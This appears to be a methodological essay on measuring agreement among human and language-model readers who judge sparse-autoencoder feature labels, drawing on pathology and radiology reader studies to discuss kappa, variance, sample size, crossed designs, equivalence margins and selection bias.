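### How well trained pathologists agree

*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) describes courses that taught 751 pathologists to read a stain for PD-L1, a protein found on some tumour cells. Pathologists estimate the percentage of living tumour cells that are stained, and cut-offs of 1% and 50% help doctors choose a treatment. Participants heard a lecture, watched an expert work through examples, practised on five cases and then scored 20 test cases. Those on the two-day course scored another 25 cases the next day, including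 15 repeats under new identification numbers. Three experts had set the reference scores by judging each case independently and then agreeing on an answer.

| | 1% cut-off | 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that matched the reference | 95.6% | 87.3% |
| Kappa with the reference | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Repeat readings that matched the reader's own first answer | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Kappa with the reader's own first answer | 0.87 | 0.83 |

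These results are good given that the organisers included many cases close to the cut-offs. Even so, 30% of participants missed the pass mark of 85% agreement on every measure their course tested.

The experts put case 57 at 60%, but the participants' average was 44.6%, and nearly half the participants placed it below the 50% cut-off. Bänfer and colleagues count those readings as errors, but the readings could equally be evidence that the experts' score was too high.

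Experts who work without a shared course can differ more. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, a panel of expert pathologists reviewed 792 slides of skin lesions. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two readers, was 0.70 overall but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma. Individual pathologists placed between 4.7% and 18.6% of slides in that category. By these standards, a kappa of 0.7 would be respectable for a concept as abstract as withholding.

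### Vague labels, hard cases and careless readers

Low agreement can have several causes, which need different remedies. Researchers can't distinguish these causes from a single round of readings, but they often can after the same readers do a second round.

| Cause | Example | What repeat readings look like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague label | One reader counts a lawyer's silence about a client as withholding, and another doesn't | Readers repeat their own answers but keep differing from one another | Rewrite the definition |
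| Hard case | A manager's short reply could be evasive or just short | Many readers change their answers on the same passages | Record the passage as uncertain |
| Careless reader | Somebody overlooks an open refusal to comment | One reader changes answers on passages that the others find easy | Retrain or replace the reader |

At the 50% cut-off, 12.7% of PD-L1 readings differed from the reference. If these had been independent slips, equally likely on every case, a reader's two answers on the same case would have differed about 2 × 0.127 × 0.873 = 22% of the time, but they differed only 8.6% of the time. Carelessness is therefore probably not the main cause. Readers seem to have repeated many of their "mistakes", as they would if they judged the cut-off differently from the experts. But the two readings were only one day apart, so some readers may have remembered their answers.

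Better definitions can improve agreement. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* had 187 pathologists interpret cases using two editions of the manual for staging melanoma. For the earliest stage of invasive melanoma, their agreement with the reference diagnosis rose from 44% under the older criteria to 54% under the newer ones. This modest improvement suggests that the wording of the criteria was only part of the problem.

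For some cases, a better definition may not be enough. Breast biopsies sometimes show atypia, which is cells that look abnormal but are not cancer. Andrew Beck, in *Progress in Medicine* (2015), summarises a study by Joann Elmore and colleagues in which agreement was 96% for invasive breast cancer but 48% for atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who saw the same biopsy again after six months repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 53% for atypia. They agreed with themselves about atypia hardly more often than they agreed with others. Differences in personal definitions therefore can't explain much of the disagreement about atypia, unless people also change their definitions within six months.

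The choice of cases also affects measured agreement. For *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish experts reviewed ten biopsies that local groups had failed to agree on. A panel like this can find out what makes a case hard, but its results would greatly understate the experts' reliability on ordinary biopsies.

Some readers are consistently strict or lenient, and researchers can in principle correct for that. *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?* tested such a correction with 15 pathologists, who estimated the percentage of dividing cells in three breast tumours twice, four months apart. Kappa was between 0.01 and 0.04 the second time. The researchers then adjusted each pathologist's results using their scores on three other tumours, but the spread stayed just as wide. Three tumours are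 very few, but the failure suggests that a reader who scores one tumour high doesn't reliably score the next one high.

Repeat readings are informative only if readers don't recognise the material. In *Early identification of neoadjuvant therapy non-response via multimodal immune-imaging biomarkers*, a pathologist read all the slides again after eight weeks without access to the first results. A label study could repeat readings with less work by mixing some earlier passages into a later session without telling readers which ones.

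### Human agreement on features

*From Input to Output* is one of the few studies of features that measure agreement between people. Its automated system describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and promote affectionate words such as "cute". Two blinded annotators, both researchers with SAE experience, rated the plausibility of 40 such descriptions from 1 to 5.

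The two raters agreed well. Their weighted kappa was 0.84, and 92.5% of their ratings were within a point of each other. When the ratings were reduced to pass or fail, with 4 as the pass mark, they agreed on 37 of the 40 features, for an unweighted kappa of 0.83. But the researchers had chosen the features to cover low, middle and high system scores, and this variety makes a high kappa easier to get. If 90% of the features had passed, agreement on 37 of the 40 would have given a kappa of about 0.58.

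The annotators also classified the connection between a feature's inputs and outputs. "Equivalent" meant the same concept on both sides, "shift" meant different concepts with a recognisable link, and "break" meant no clear link. They agreed on this classification for only 28 features, with a kappa of 0.58. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 29% by chance. Two people who use three categories at the same rates must agree at least a third of the time by chance, so these annotators used the categories at different rates. A vague definition would produce such a difference, although repeat readings would be needed to confirm that this was the cause.

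This weakness affects one of the paper's main results. Among features with reliable descriptions on both sides, the paper classifies 70.7% as "shift" or "break". A language model made these classifications, but the paper compares the model with the annotators only on its plausibility scores, not on its choice of category.

More often, readers work together. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on attention layers, which move information between tokens in a language model. Two of the authors examined 30 random features from each SAE and called a feature interpretable if they could find a clear explanation for it. Their standard was fairly strict, requiring, for example, a pattern that appeared in all 20 top-activating examples and also held at weaker activations. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an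 average of 80% of the features passed, ranging from 60% to 97% by layer.

Kissane and colleagues have no measure of agreement because their two raters inspected the features "collectively". They give confidence intervals, such as 41% to 77% for the lowest-scoring layer, which account for the random choice of 30 features but not for the possibility that two other raters would have applied a different standard. They also acknowledge that they probably accepted some features that respond to several things and overlooked some abstract ones. Recording separate verdicts before discussing them would have taken little extra time and shown how often the two raters differed.

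### EleutherAI's intruder study

Language models now do most of the reading in this field, so it matters how closely their answers match people's. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) has the most detailed comparison, in which both people and models did the intruder task. It used SAEs from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Each question showed five passages of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature at strengths within the same tenth of its range, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. Markers showed which tokens activated the feature, except in the intruder, where they were on random tokens.

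The authors were the human readers. They saw features in random order, to limit what they could learn from one question to the next, and didn't know which part of the activation range the passages came from. Across 56 features, they found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% for the strongest activations. It was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

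Claude 3.5 Sonnet then did the same task for the same features, and its scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.85. Most features scored higher with human readers than with Claude, which Paulo and Belrose see as an encouraging sign that models aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

The human scores are rough because people answered only 10 to 20 questions for most features and as few as eight for some. With 15 questions, a feature whose intruder a person can find 65% of the time could easily score between 40% and 90%. This noise lowers the measured correlation, so the true correlation between human and Claude scores may be higher than 0.85.

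Other aspects of the design could make the match look better than it is. In the intruder, a marker might fall on "of" or "the" while the markers in the other passages all fall on similar words. Both people and models could use this clue without understanding the feature. The authors also had far more practice with such material than most people have. Their stake in the result matters less than it would in a rating task, because each question had a right answer that they didn't know.

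A smaller test compared two people on 40 features, with three to five questions per feature. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87, while Claude's correlations with the two people were 0.86 and 0.69. The 0.87 is surprisingly high for so few questions, possibly because both people saw the same questions, so an unusually obvious intruder would have raised both scores.

Agreement with the human scores depended on the model, and even more on the task. Correlations ranged from 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B, which found only 27% of the intruders, to 0.84 for Claude. On the same features, the human scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with "detection" scores, for which a model reads a feature's label and predicts which passages activate it. A model that matches people on one task may be a poor substitute for them on another.

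Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activated the feature and the intruder differed only in strength. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, readers would do no better than guessing, which is right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when four passages came from the top of the range and one from the bottom, but only about 13% of the time when four came from the bottom and one from the top. No people took this version, but the model's results suggest that agreement about a feature's strongest passages may not extend to its weaker ones.

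### Matching answers and shared mistakes

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a model on a different task. Three annotators, recruited at a university and with high-school-level English, studied examples of 30 features from Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they wrote an explanation and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it, making 450 predictions each. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time on average. But each feature also received a human score and a model score, equal to the share of correct predictions, and the correlation between these scores averaged only 0.74, with a range of 0.63 to 0.86.

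The two results are compatible. GPT-5-mini's predictions were correct about 92% of the time on the larger samples from the same two types of SAE, so most features probably had similar, high scores. With 15 predictions per feature, one different answer moves a score by almost seven percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking of features with such similar scores.

The average annotator agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3% of the 450 predictions for these 30 features, differing on only about 12. If GPT-5-mini was also right 92% of the time on these features, it made about 36 mistakes, and the average annotator must have repeated at least 24 of them. Independent readers with 92% accuracy would have matched each other only about 85% of the time. The likely explanation is that the people and the model saw the same examples of each feature and were misled by them in the same way. Jin and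 colleagues treat the agreement as support for using GPT-5-mini in place of people. It is, but it also shows that adding human readers would have corrected few of the model's errors.

Other studies have no human readers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* had two blinded models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, rate the coherence of 75 features on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between their ratings was 0.74. Average scores were 3.59 for the standard SAE, 3.72 for a moderately compressed one and 2.83 for the most compressed. The large drop for the most compressed SAE is probably real, because neither model knew where the features came from. Each model rated every feature three times, but on its least random setting, where repeated answers would mostly be the same. Repeating the ratings this way is a much weaker test of consistency than asking a person to reread the material after two months.

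The table below lists the correlations. The studies used different tasks and two types of correlation, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Task | Person with person | Person with model | Model with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intruder, 56 features | Not measured | 0.64–0.84 | 0.58–0.91 |
| Finding the intruder, 40 features | 0.87 | 0.69 and 0.86 | Not measured |
| Rating plausibility, 40 features | 0.87 | 0.78 and 0.81 | 0.65 (on a set of 250 features) |
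| Predicting firing, 30 features | Not reported | 0.63–0.86 | 0.81–0.94 (on larger samples) |
| Rating coherence, 75 features | No human readers | No human readers | 0.74 |

A fair test for replacing a person with a model is whether the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. *Low-risk prostate lesions* describes an example from pathology, in which 23 pathologists graded prostate biopsies. Kappa between pairs of pathologists ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, and a deep learning system averaged 0.62, near the bottom of the human range. Among the feature studies, only two rows of the table allow this comparison. In both, models come close to people but seem to fall slightly short, and each row involves only two people and 40 features.

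Medical imaging studies also often lack the necessary data. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, reviewed 263 studies of systems that produce brain scans from incomplete measurements, and found only 18 that recorded both an automatic quality score and a reader's assessment of the same images. In one well-known set of comparisons, the radiologists' rankings agreed only weakly with one another, at 0.46 and 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. When agreement among radiologists is this low, matching their rankings is weak evidence that an automatic score is good.

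### Are humans the gold standard?

Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the "gold standard" and accept model readers only to the extent that their judgments correlate strongly with people's. This makes sense if "interpretable" means that a person can understand the feature. Under that definition, a model that found a pattern no person could follow would not be measuring interpretability.

But people also miss real patterns. *From Input to Output* describes a feature whose 45 published examples mostly involved the English word "the". When the system tried almost every token in the model's vocabulary, the feature fired on forms such as the Italian "nella" ("in the") and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. A reader who knew only English would probably have called this feature uninterpretable or labelled it "the". Strong models can read all of these languages, don't get tired,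 and can read thousands of passages for the price of a few human judgments. Disagreement with annotators who have high-school-level English therefore seems a weak reason to overrule a strong model.

The right standard for comparing readers depends on what a label claims. For a claim about topic, the better reader is the one that predicts the feature's activity more accurately. For a claim about conduct, such as withholding, a strong model may be better than a person at noticing that an answer omits one of 40 defects in a long document. But people still have to decide whether the omission counts as withholding, because that depends on what they mean by the word and why withholding worries them.

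### When the same model writes and scores labels

A model that scores its own labels may overrate them, because it can repeat the same misunderstanding when writing and scoring. Suppose a model sees passages about press officers who refuse to comment and writes the label "withholding information". If it then reads "withholding" as "refusing to comment", it will predict the feature's activity very well, and the label will get a high score. A person who reads the label will wrongly expect the feature to fire on hidden diagnoses and concealed defects too.

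In *From Input to Output*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the feature descriptions. It revised each one for up to ten rounds and kept the version that scored best, which raised the share of features that passed all the tests from 8% to 80%. This procedure could easily favour descriptions that appeal to DeepSeek in particular. To reduce this risk, the researchers asked GPT-5.6-Sol to judge the results again without seeing the original scores. The two models agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions for descriptions of a feature's output, and on 80.4% for descriptions of how its inputs and outputs are connected.

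Much of the agreement in the second figure could be due to chance. If each model passed 80% of the descriptions, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.39. If GPT-5.6-Sol mostly rejected descriptions that DeepSeek had passed, the original pass rate was also too high, whereas disagreements split about evenly in both directions would leave it roughly unchanged.

A second model can also share the first model's errors, particularly if both come from the same developer. Jin and colleagues checked GPT-5-mini's scores against GPT-5's and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.94, but similar training could explain part of that agreement. People are a better check on this problem because the labels are meant for them. Researchers can give a model's labels to people who haven't seen the examples and ask them to predict where the features fire. If the model predicts correctly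 90% of the time and people only 65%, the label is useful to the model but misleads the people who rely on it.

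## How many readers and features a study needs

A study of labels uses a few readers and a sample of features, but researchers usually want its conclusion to apply to other readers and features. Suppose one careful reader judges 160 features and finds that the labels fit 70% of them. If this reader is more lenient than most people, the figure is too high, and having the same reader judge another 160 features won't correct it. In the heart study, the two experts' judgments supported opposite conclusions about the colour maps.

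Radiologists deal with this through multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several people interpret the same scans. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014) explain in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* that once a radiologist has viewed 20 cases, researchers learn less from showing that person 20 more than from showing the first 20 to somebody else.

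The features in a study are a sample, just as the readers are. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* shows that in brain-scanning experiments, using only a few pictures or words can make an effect look much more dependable than it is, even with many volunteers. Similarly, a study in which 50 readers all judge the same four features can't establish much about SAE features in general.

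### The variance of a mean score

Suppose each reader gets a score between 0 and 1 on each feature, such as the share of new passages on which they correctly predict whether it fires. In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every feature. With R readers and F features, the variance of the mean score is

σ²(reader)/R + σ²(feature)/F + σ²(interaction and error)/(RF).

The first variance measures how much readers differ in their average scores, and the second measures how much features differ in theirs. The third covers everything else, including mistakes and features that puzzle one reader but not others. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is roughly how far the study's mean is likely to be from the mean for all possible readers and features.

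A study with enough money for 160 readings could use one reader on 160 features or five readers on the same 32 features. If the variance is 0.01 between readers, 0.04 between features and 0.05 for the residual, one reader gives a mean with variance 0.01 + 0.00025 + 0.0003 = 0.0106, for a standard error of about 0.10. Five readers give 0.002 + 0.00125 + 0.0003 = 0.0036, for a standard error of about 0.06.

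| Readers | Features | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.076 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.060 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.070 |
| 160 | 1 | 0.201 |

The best ratio of readers to features equals the ratio of their variances. Here that is one to four, or about six readers and 25 features. *How Many Participants?* reports a similar pattern in simulated reaction-time experiments. With the total number of trials fixed, spreading them over more people usually helped, and going from 10 to 30 people brought large gains.

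With a single reader, the standard error in this example can never fall below 0.10, however many features that reader judges. A researcher who had only that reader's 160 scores would calculate a standard error of √(0.09/160), or 0.024, which is about a quarter of the true value. The estimate is too low because one person's scores contain no information about how much other people would differ.

Using five readers doesn't prevent this mistake if the analysis treats their 160 scores as independent, which would give 0.025 instead of 0.060. Correcting it can require more raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for one set of toxicity ratings rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for each rater's behavior across items.

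### Comparing two methods

When the same readers judge two methods, a lenient reader raises both scores, so the leniency cancels out of the difference between them. If both methods label the same features, much of the variation between features cancels too. The difference still varies from reader to reader and from feature to feature.

Suppose the difference between methods has a variance of 0.002 across readers and 0.01 across features, with a residual variance of 0.06. The table uses these invented values along with the earlier ones. In each row, five readers judge 32 features for each method.

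| Design | Standard error of the difference | Smallest statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different readers and features for each method | 0.084 | 0.17 |
| Same readers, different features | 0.059 | 0.12 |
| Same readers and features | 0.033 | 0.06 |

A study comparing two labelling methods can use the last design, but one comparing two SAEs generally can't, because each SAE has its own features. The SAE study therefore needs more features to reach the same precision.

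Readers can differ widely. In the blinded pilot by Zhou and colleagues, EnergyDPS led MACO by an average of 0.86 points, but the lead varied so much among the four human raters that the average has a standard error of about 0.57. Adding more raters would reduce that error, whereas showing the same four 1,000 features instead of 100 would hardly change it.

Radiologists can estimate these variances from a pilot and use them to plan a study. Hillis and Schartz (2018) did this in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, using a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan from 114 patients. They calculated how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC.

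| Readers | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

If the conclusion only had to hold for the same five readers, 126 patients would be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study meant to apply to readers in general. If a study has fewer than four, they advise researchers to limit their conclusions to those readers.

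Model readers have the same problem. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had nine language models score the answers of 42 AI systems and calculated how much of the variation in average scores reflected real differences between the systems. This share could not exceed 60% on the benchmark MT-Bench when a single judge rated answers from 0 to 5, however many questions the judge scored. Restricting the panel to six current models raised the limit to about 80%.

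Having judges choose the better of two answers, instead of rating each one, helped far more and raised the limit to 98.6%. But it introduced a new bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Researchers could similarly ask readers which of two labels fits a feature better, showing each pair in both orders. It is uncertain whether people would become as consistent as Anand's judges did.

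### Several passages for each feature

Readers usually judge many passages for each feature, which adds another source of variation. If each feature has *n* passages, the variance of the mean gains a term σ²(passage)/(*Fn*). More passages shrink this term but leave σ²(feature)/*F* unchanged.

Suppose the feature variance is 0.04 and the passage variance is 0.12, ignoring differences between readers. A study with 32 features and ten passages per feature has a standard error of 0.040. If the same 320 passages are spread over eight features, the standard error is 0.073, and even unlimited passages for those eight features would reduce it only to 0.071.

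If a study measures only how well people can predict one feature from its label, such as "withholding information", adding other features doesn't help, but going from 10 passages to 40 cuts the standard error from 0.11 to 0.055.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that the choice of passages can matter more than the SAE. They scored about 250 features at a time with language models and repeated the process with different random draws of activating examples. For one of their four scores, on the smaller of two models, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but on three of the four scores the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. A study with one small draw per feature may therefore estimate the average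 well and still produce a worthless ranking.

Judging individual items can also take many more readers than estimating an average across items. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had nine people rate an interpretability system's outputs for qualities such as correctness and usefulness. On average, only about 7% of the variation in single ratings reflected consistent differences between the outputs. Averaging all nine people's ratings raised this to 38%, and reaching 80% would take nearly 60 people by the usual formula. Yet 78% of paired ratings were within a point of each other. The paper attributes the low percentages to raters with different expertise using the scale differently, but they could also be low because the outputs were similar in quality.

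### Crossed and split designs

In a split design, each reader or group of readers judges a different set of cases. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* divided 480 prostate scans among 16 radiologists, who each read 30 of them with and without the software. That took 960 readings, compared with 15,360 for a fully crossed study of the same scans.

Splitting the readers between methods is less attractive. Hillis and Schartz calculate that the aorta study would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings if each reader used only one kind of scan, compared with eight readers and 2,144 readings in a crossed study with almost the same number of patients. They recommend the separate-reader design mainly when readers are trained in only one method, which is rarely the case for labels.

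Most imaging studies are fully crossed, partly because patients are scarce and each one needs a reference standard. Features are far easier to get, since an SAE can supply millions, and the main constraint is readers' time. Splitting the features is therefore much more appealing here. With the variances used earlier, 160 readings could be arranged as follows.

| Arrangement | Different features | Standard error | Features that show whether readers disagree |
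|---|---|---|---|
| Five readers judge the same 32 features | 32 | 0.060 | 32 |
| Five readers judge 32 different features each | 160 | 0.051 | None |
| Five readers share 16 features and judge 16 more each | 96 | 0.055 | 16 |

The last arrangement seems the best compromise because it gives up a little precision in the mean but still lets researchers measure agreement. A similar trade-off applies to passages or images within a feature. In planning its crowd study, *Beyond Top Activations* found that one or two raters per image gave the best value at most budgets. But every reader needs training, and if that takes hours, it may be cheaper to have a few people each judge many features.

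### When readers need a gap

A reader who sees the same feature twice under different conditions may remember it. Haygood and colleagues distinguish designs that therefore need a time gap between readings from those that don't. Readers need a gap when they judge the same material separately under each condition, for example with one proposed label in March and another in April. They don't need one when they compare two labels side by side, or when they answer without the context and then immediately with it, because the second answer is supposed to build on the first. Comparing two SAEs also needs no gap if each feature appears only once.

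Mallett and colleagues describe a gap of at least a month as common. Shorter gaps are risky because readers may remember cases. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (2026), Fink, Römer and colleagues showed 33 radiologists ten chest X-rays each, without mentioning that a memory test would follow. A median of 35 hours later, the radiologists saw new X-rays of six of those patients, mixed with X-rays of six patients they hadn't seen before. They said they remembered 50% of the returning patients and 20% of the new ones.

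A story about a woman who hides a diagnosis from her husband is probably easier to remember than a chest X-ray. Using new passages for the second reading would help, but a reader who worked out the pattern the first time may still recognise it. Haygood and colleagues cite research on non-medical images in which memory fell sharply over the first month, though people could remember some of the remaining images for a year. Giving the second condition to different readers avoids the problem but loses the comparison within each reader. If the same people must do both, researchers can vary which condition each person does first, as in the heart study.

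### What researchers do in practice

Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies, nearly all of which had each reader interpret every case. The median number of readers was six, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten. Six is acceptable by Hillis and Schartz's standards, and it is more than most human studies of feature labels have had, except those that recruited crowds online.

Reporting was weaker. Eleven of the 51 studies didn't describe the readers' experience, and 28 left it unclear whether readers knew how common disease was among the cases. Thirteen gave no results for individual readers, so nobody could check whether one unusual reader had produced the result. Typical reporting may be worse, because the reviewers found these studies through their citations of papers on statistical methods, which careful researchers are more likely to cite.

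Two studies from the same group at Google DeepMind are among the larger blinded comparisons of SAE features. One of them, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), introduced the Gated SAE, which uses separate calculations to determine whether a feature fires and how strongly. Five raters judged 150 features from the model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The features came from Gated and standard SAEs at several layers and sites (types of activity within a layer). Raters saw the features in random order and answered whether each was interpretable with "No" (scored 0), "Maybe" (1) or "Yes" (2).

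Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The *p*-value was 0.06 on a one-sided test, which checks for an advantage in only one direction. Because of a debugging problem, raters judged the features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew which site those features came from. This is probably a minor flaw, because it didn't reveal which SAE each feature came from.

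The analysis paired each Gated feature with a standard one from the same model, layer and site, judged by the same rater. Pairing removes the effect of some raters being stricter overall than others. But only one rater judged each feature, so when a rater answered "Maybe", there is no way to tell whether the feature was borderline or another rater would have said "Yes". In *From Input to Output*, both annotators rated every feature, so the paper could report how often they disagreed. The Gated analysis also treats the pairs as independent, although each rater supplied at least 12 of them. If raters differed in how much they preferred Gated features, the interval is too narrow for a conclusion about new raters.

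*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same method to compare JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs set a feature's strength to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, and TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings, or 135 per type. They saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The three types received similar ratings, and the paper concludes that they are similarly interpretable. It reports no measure of agreement between raters.

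With 135 ratings per type, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. If about 60% of features in each group had received a "Yes", the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two types would extend about 12 percentage points either way, even if the ratings were independent. An automated test in the same paper, with 1,000 features per SAE, found a small improvement from Gated to JumpReLU.

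### Showing that two methods are equally good

A study that finds no significant difference may have compared two equally good methods, or it may have been too small to tell them apart. Researchers often present a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence, as they did in 16 of the studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed.

To show equivalence, researchers first have to choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. The methods are equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies within the margin in both directions. A weaker claim, non-inferiority, requires only that the new method isn't worse by more than the margin. Researchers should set the margin before they see the results so that they can't choose one to fit the interval.

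If the Gated team had chosen a margin of 0.2 points in advance, the interval from 0 to 0.26 would have shown that Gated features were not inferior, at least for these raters. It would not have shown equivalence, because an advantage of 0.26, which exceeds the margin, was still plausible. The team's conclusion that Gated features are "at least comparable" is therefore reasonable, but the abstract's "similarly interpretable" slightly overstates the result.

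Krol, Duteweert and colleagues (2025), in *Four-dimensional Computed Tomography Imaging in Primary Hyperparathyroidism*, tested whether doctors could find small tumours in the neck with fewer scans, and so less radiation. They set a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 in AUC and calculated that they needed at least nine readers and 30 cases. Thirteen radiologists took part, and for the whole group, all four reduced protocols were non-inferior to the full one.

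For the six general radiologists alone, average accuracy was slightly higher with every reduced protocol than with the full one, but only one reduced protocol passed. With the smallest protocol, the difference was +0.009 with an interval from −0.059 to 0.077, so a loss larger than the margin was still possible. Krol and colleagues call such results "possibly inferior", which is more informative than "no significant difference".

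Detecting a small difference can require many judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates that a comparison of two AI systems needs about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the winner's share of preferences minus 0.5. If one system wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the comparison needs about 731 judgments. A study with 500 would be too small to detect that difference reliably, so finding no difference would not be evidence that the systems are equal.

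The paper's example takes the 56% from a pilot with 50 judgments, which is risky because an estimate from so small a pilot could be off by 14 points in either direction. Hillis and Schartz recommend starting from the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For the JumpReLU comparison, showing that two types of SAE differ by less than ten percentage points would take roughly 410 independent ratings of each type, three times as many as the study collected. Allowing for differences between raters would increase that number further.

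## Hand-picked features and demonstrations

Sample size calculations assume that researchers draw features at random, but many of the best-known features became known because somebody searched for them, or came across them and found them striking. A hand-picked example can still prove that a model contains at least one feature of a given kind, such as one that reliably responds to people withholding information, however many others the researcher looked through first.

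Hand-picked examples don't show that such features are common. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when Templeton and colleagues asked, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Someone who saw three clear borough features might easily have assumed that every borough had one. Hand-picked examples also don't show how reliable labels are in general, because a researcher who picks the feature with the neatest examples will tend to pick one with an unusually accurate label.

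### Spectrum bias

A test tried only on clear cases looks more accurate than it will be in ordinary use, a problem medical researchers call spectrum bias. For example, in the study of breast biopsies by Joann Elmore and colleagues, the same pathologists would have had 96% agreement on invasive cancers alone, but 72% on an equal mix of invasive cancers and atypia.

Selection bias can enter a label study through the features, if researchers test only those with neat labels, or through the passages. Readers will do well if they see only clear cases of withholding, such as a press officer declining to give casualty figures, and no ambiguous ones, such as a manager's short reply to a question.

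### Thirty medical features

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, studied a system that matches medical questions with passages from the research literature. They trained SAEs on the lists of numbers that represent whole questions and passages. The resulting features had labels such as "kidney stones" and "infant health". They scored these labels with a version of the explainer-and-scorer method, in which one small language model wrote each description and then estimated how likely the feature was to fire on new texts.

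Five medical experts then did a similar task. Bouchacourt and Brison took the 60 features with the best automatic scores, drew 30 of them at random, and used 15 passages on which the feature fired and 15 on which it didn't. Each expert independently read a description and a passage and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the feature was to fire. The experts' average ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the right answers and an AUC of 0.92. They classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and all three errors were on passages where the feature fired.

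These are good results, but they apply only to the 60 best-scoring features, because the 30 were drawn at random from those. Bouchacourt and Brison don't name the SAE that the 30 came from. If it was their main one, the 60 were the top 2.5% of 2,379 scored features. The model's average AUC was 0.74 across all 2,379, and between 0.62 and 0.68 on five collections of text from outside the SAE's training data.

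Selection may not explain all of the gap between 0.74 and 0.92, because five doctors may be better judges than a small model, and averaging their answers removes some individual mistakes. Asking the doctors about 30 features drawn from the full set would have taken no more of their time and would have shown how much of the gap came from selection.

The automatic scores were also rough, because the model judged at most six texts per feature, three on which the feature fired and three on which it was silent. With a worthless label, the model would still rank all three firing texts above the silent ones by chance one time in 20. Among 2,379 worthless labels, about 119 would therefore get a perfect AUC, nearly twice the number needed to fill the top 60. The experts' answers are good evidence that the top 60 was not filled entirely by luck, provided the experts read passages that were not used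 in the selection.

The passages were also clear cases, if the experts' test followed the same rules as the automatic one. Under those rules, a feature counted as firing on a text only if it was among the 20 strongest there, and as silent only if it was completely inactive. Up to 64 features can be active on a text in the main SAE, so the test left out texts where the feature ranked 21st to 64th. Even within the top 20, the model's average estimate fell from 0.45 for features ranked in the top five to 0.21 for those ranked 16th to 20th. The experts would probably have found the weaker cases harder too.

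### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A demonstration is a chosen example, often one in which researchers change a feature and watch the effect on the model's output. The best-known one comes from Templeton and colleagues, who gave the label "Golden Gate Bridge" to a feature in their largest SAE. They presented it with three others picked for being easy to interpret, and wrote that these were "not intended to be a representative example" of the rest. At that point they aimed only to show that interpretable features exist.

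"Scaling Monosemanticity" found features mainly by giving the model a prompt and checking which ones fired. The five that fired most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" were the famous Golden Gate Bridge feature and features for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

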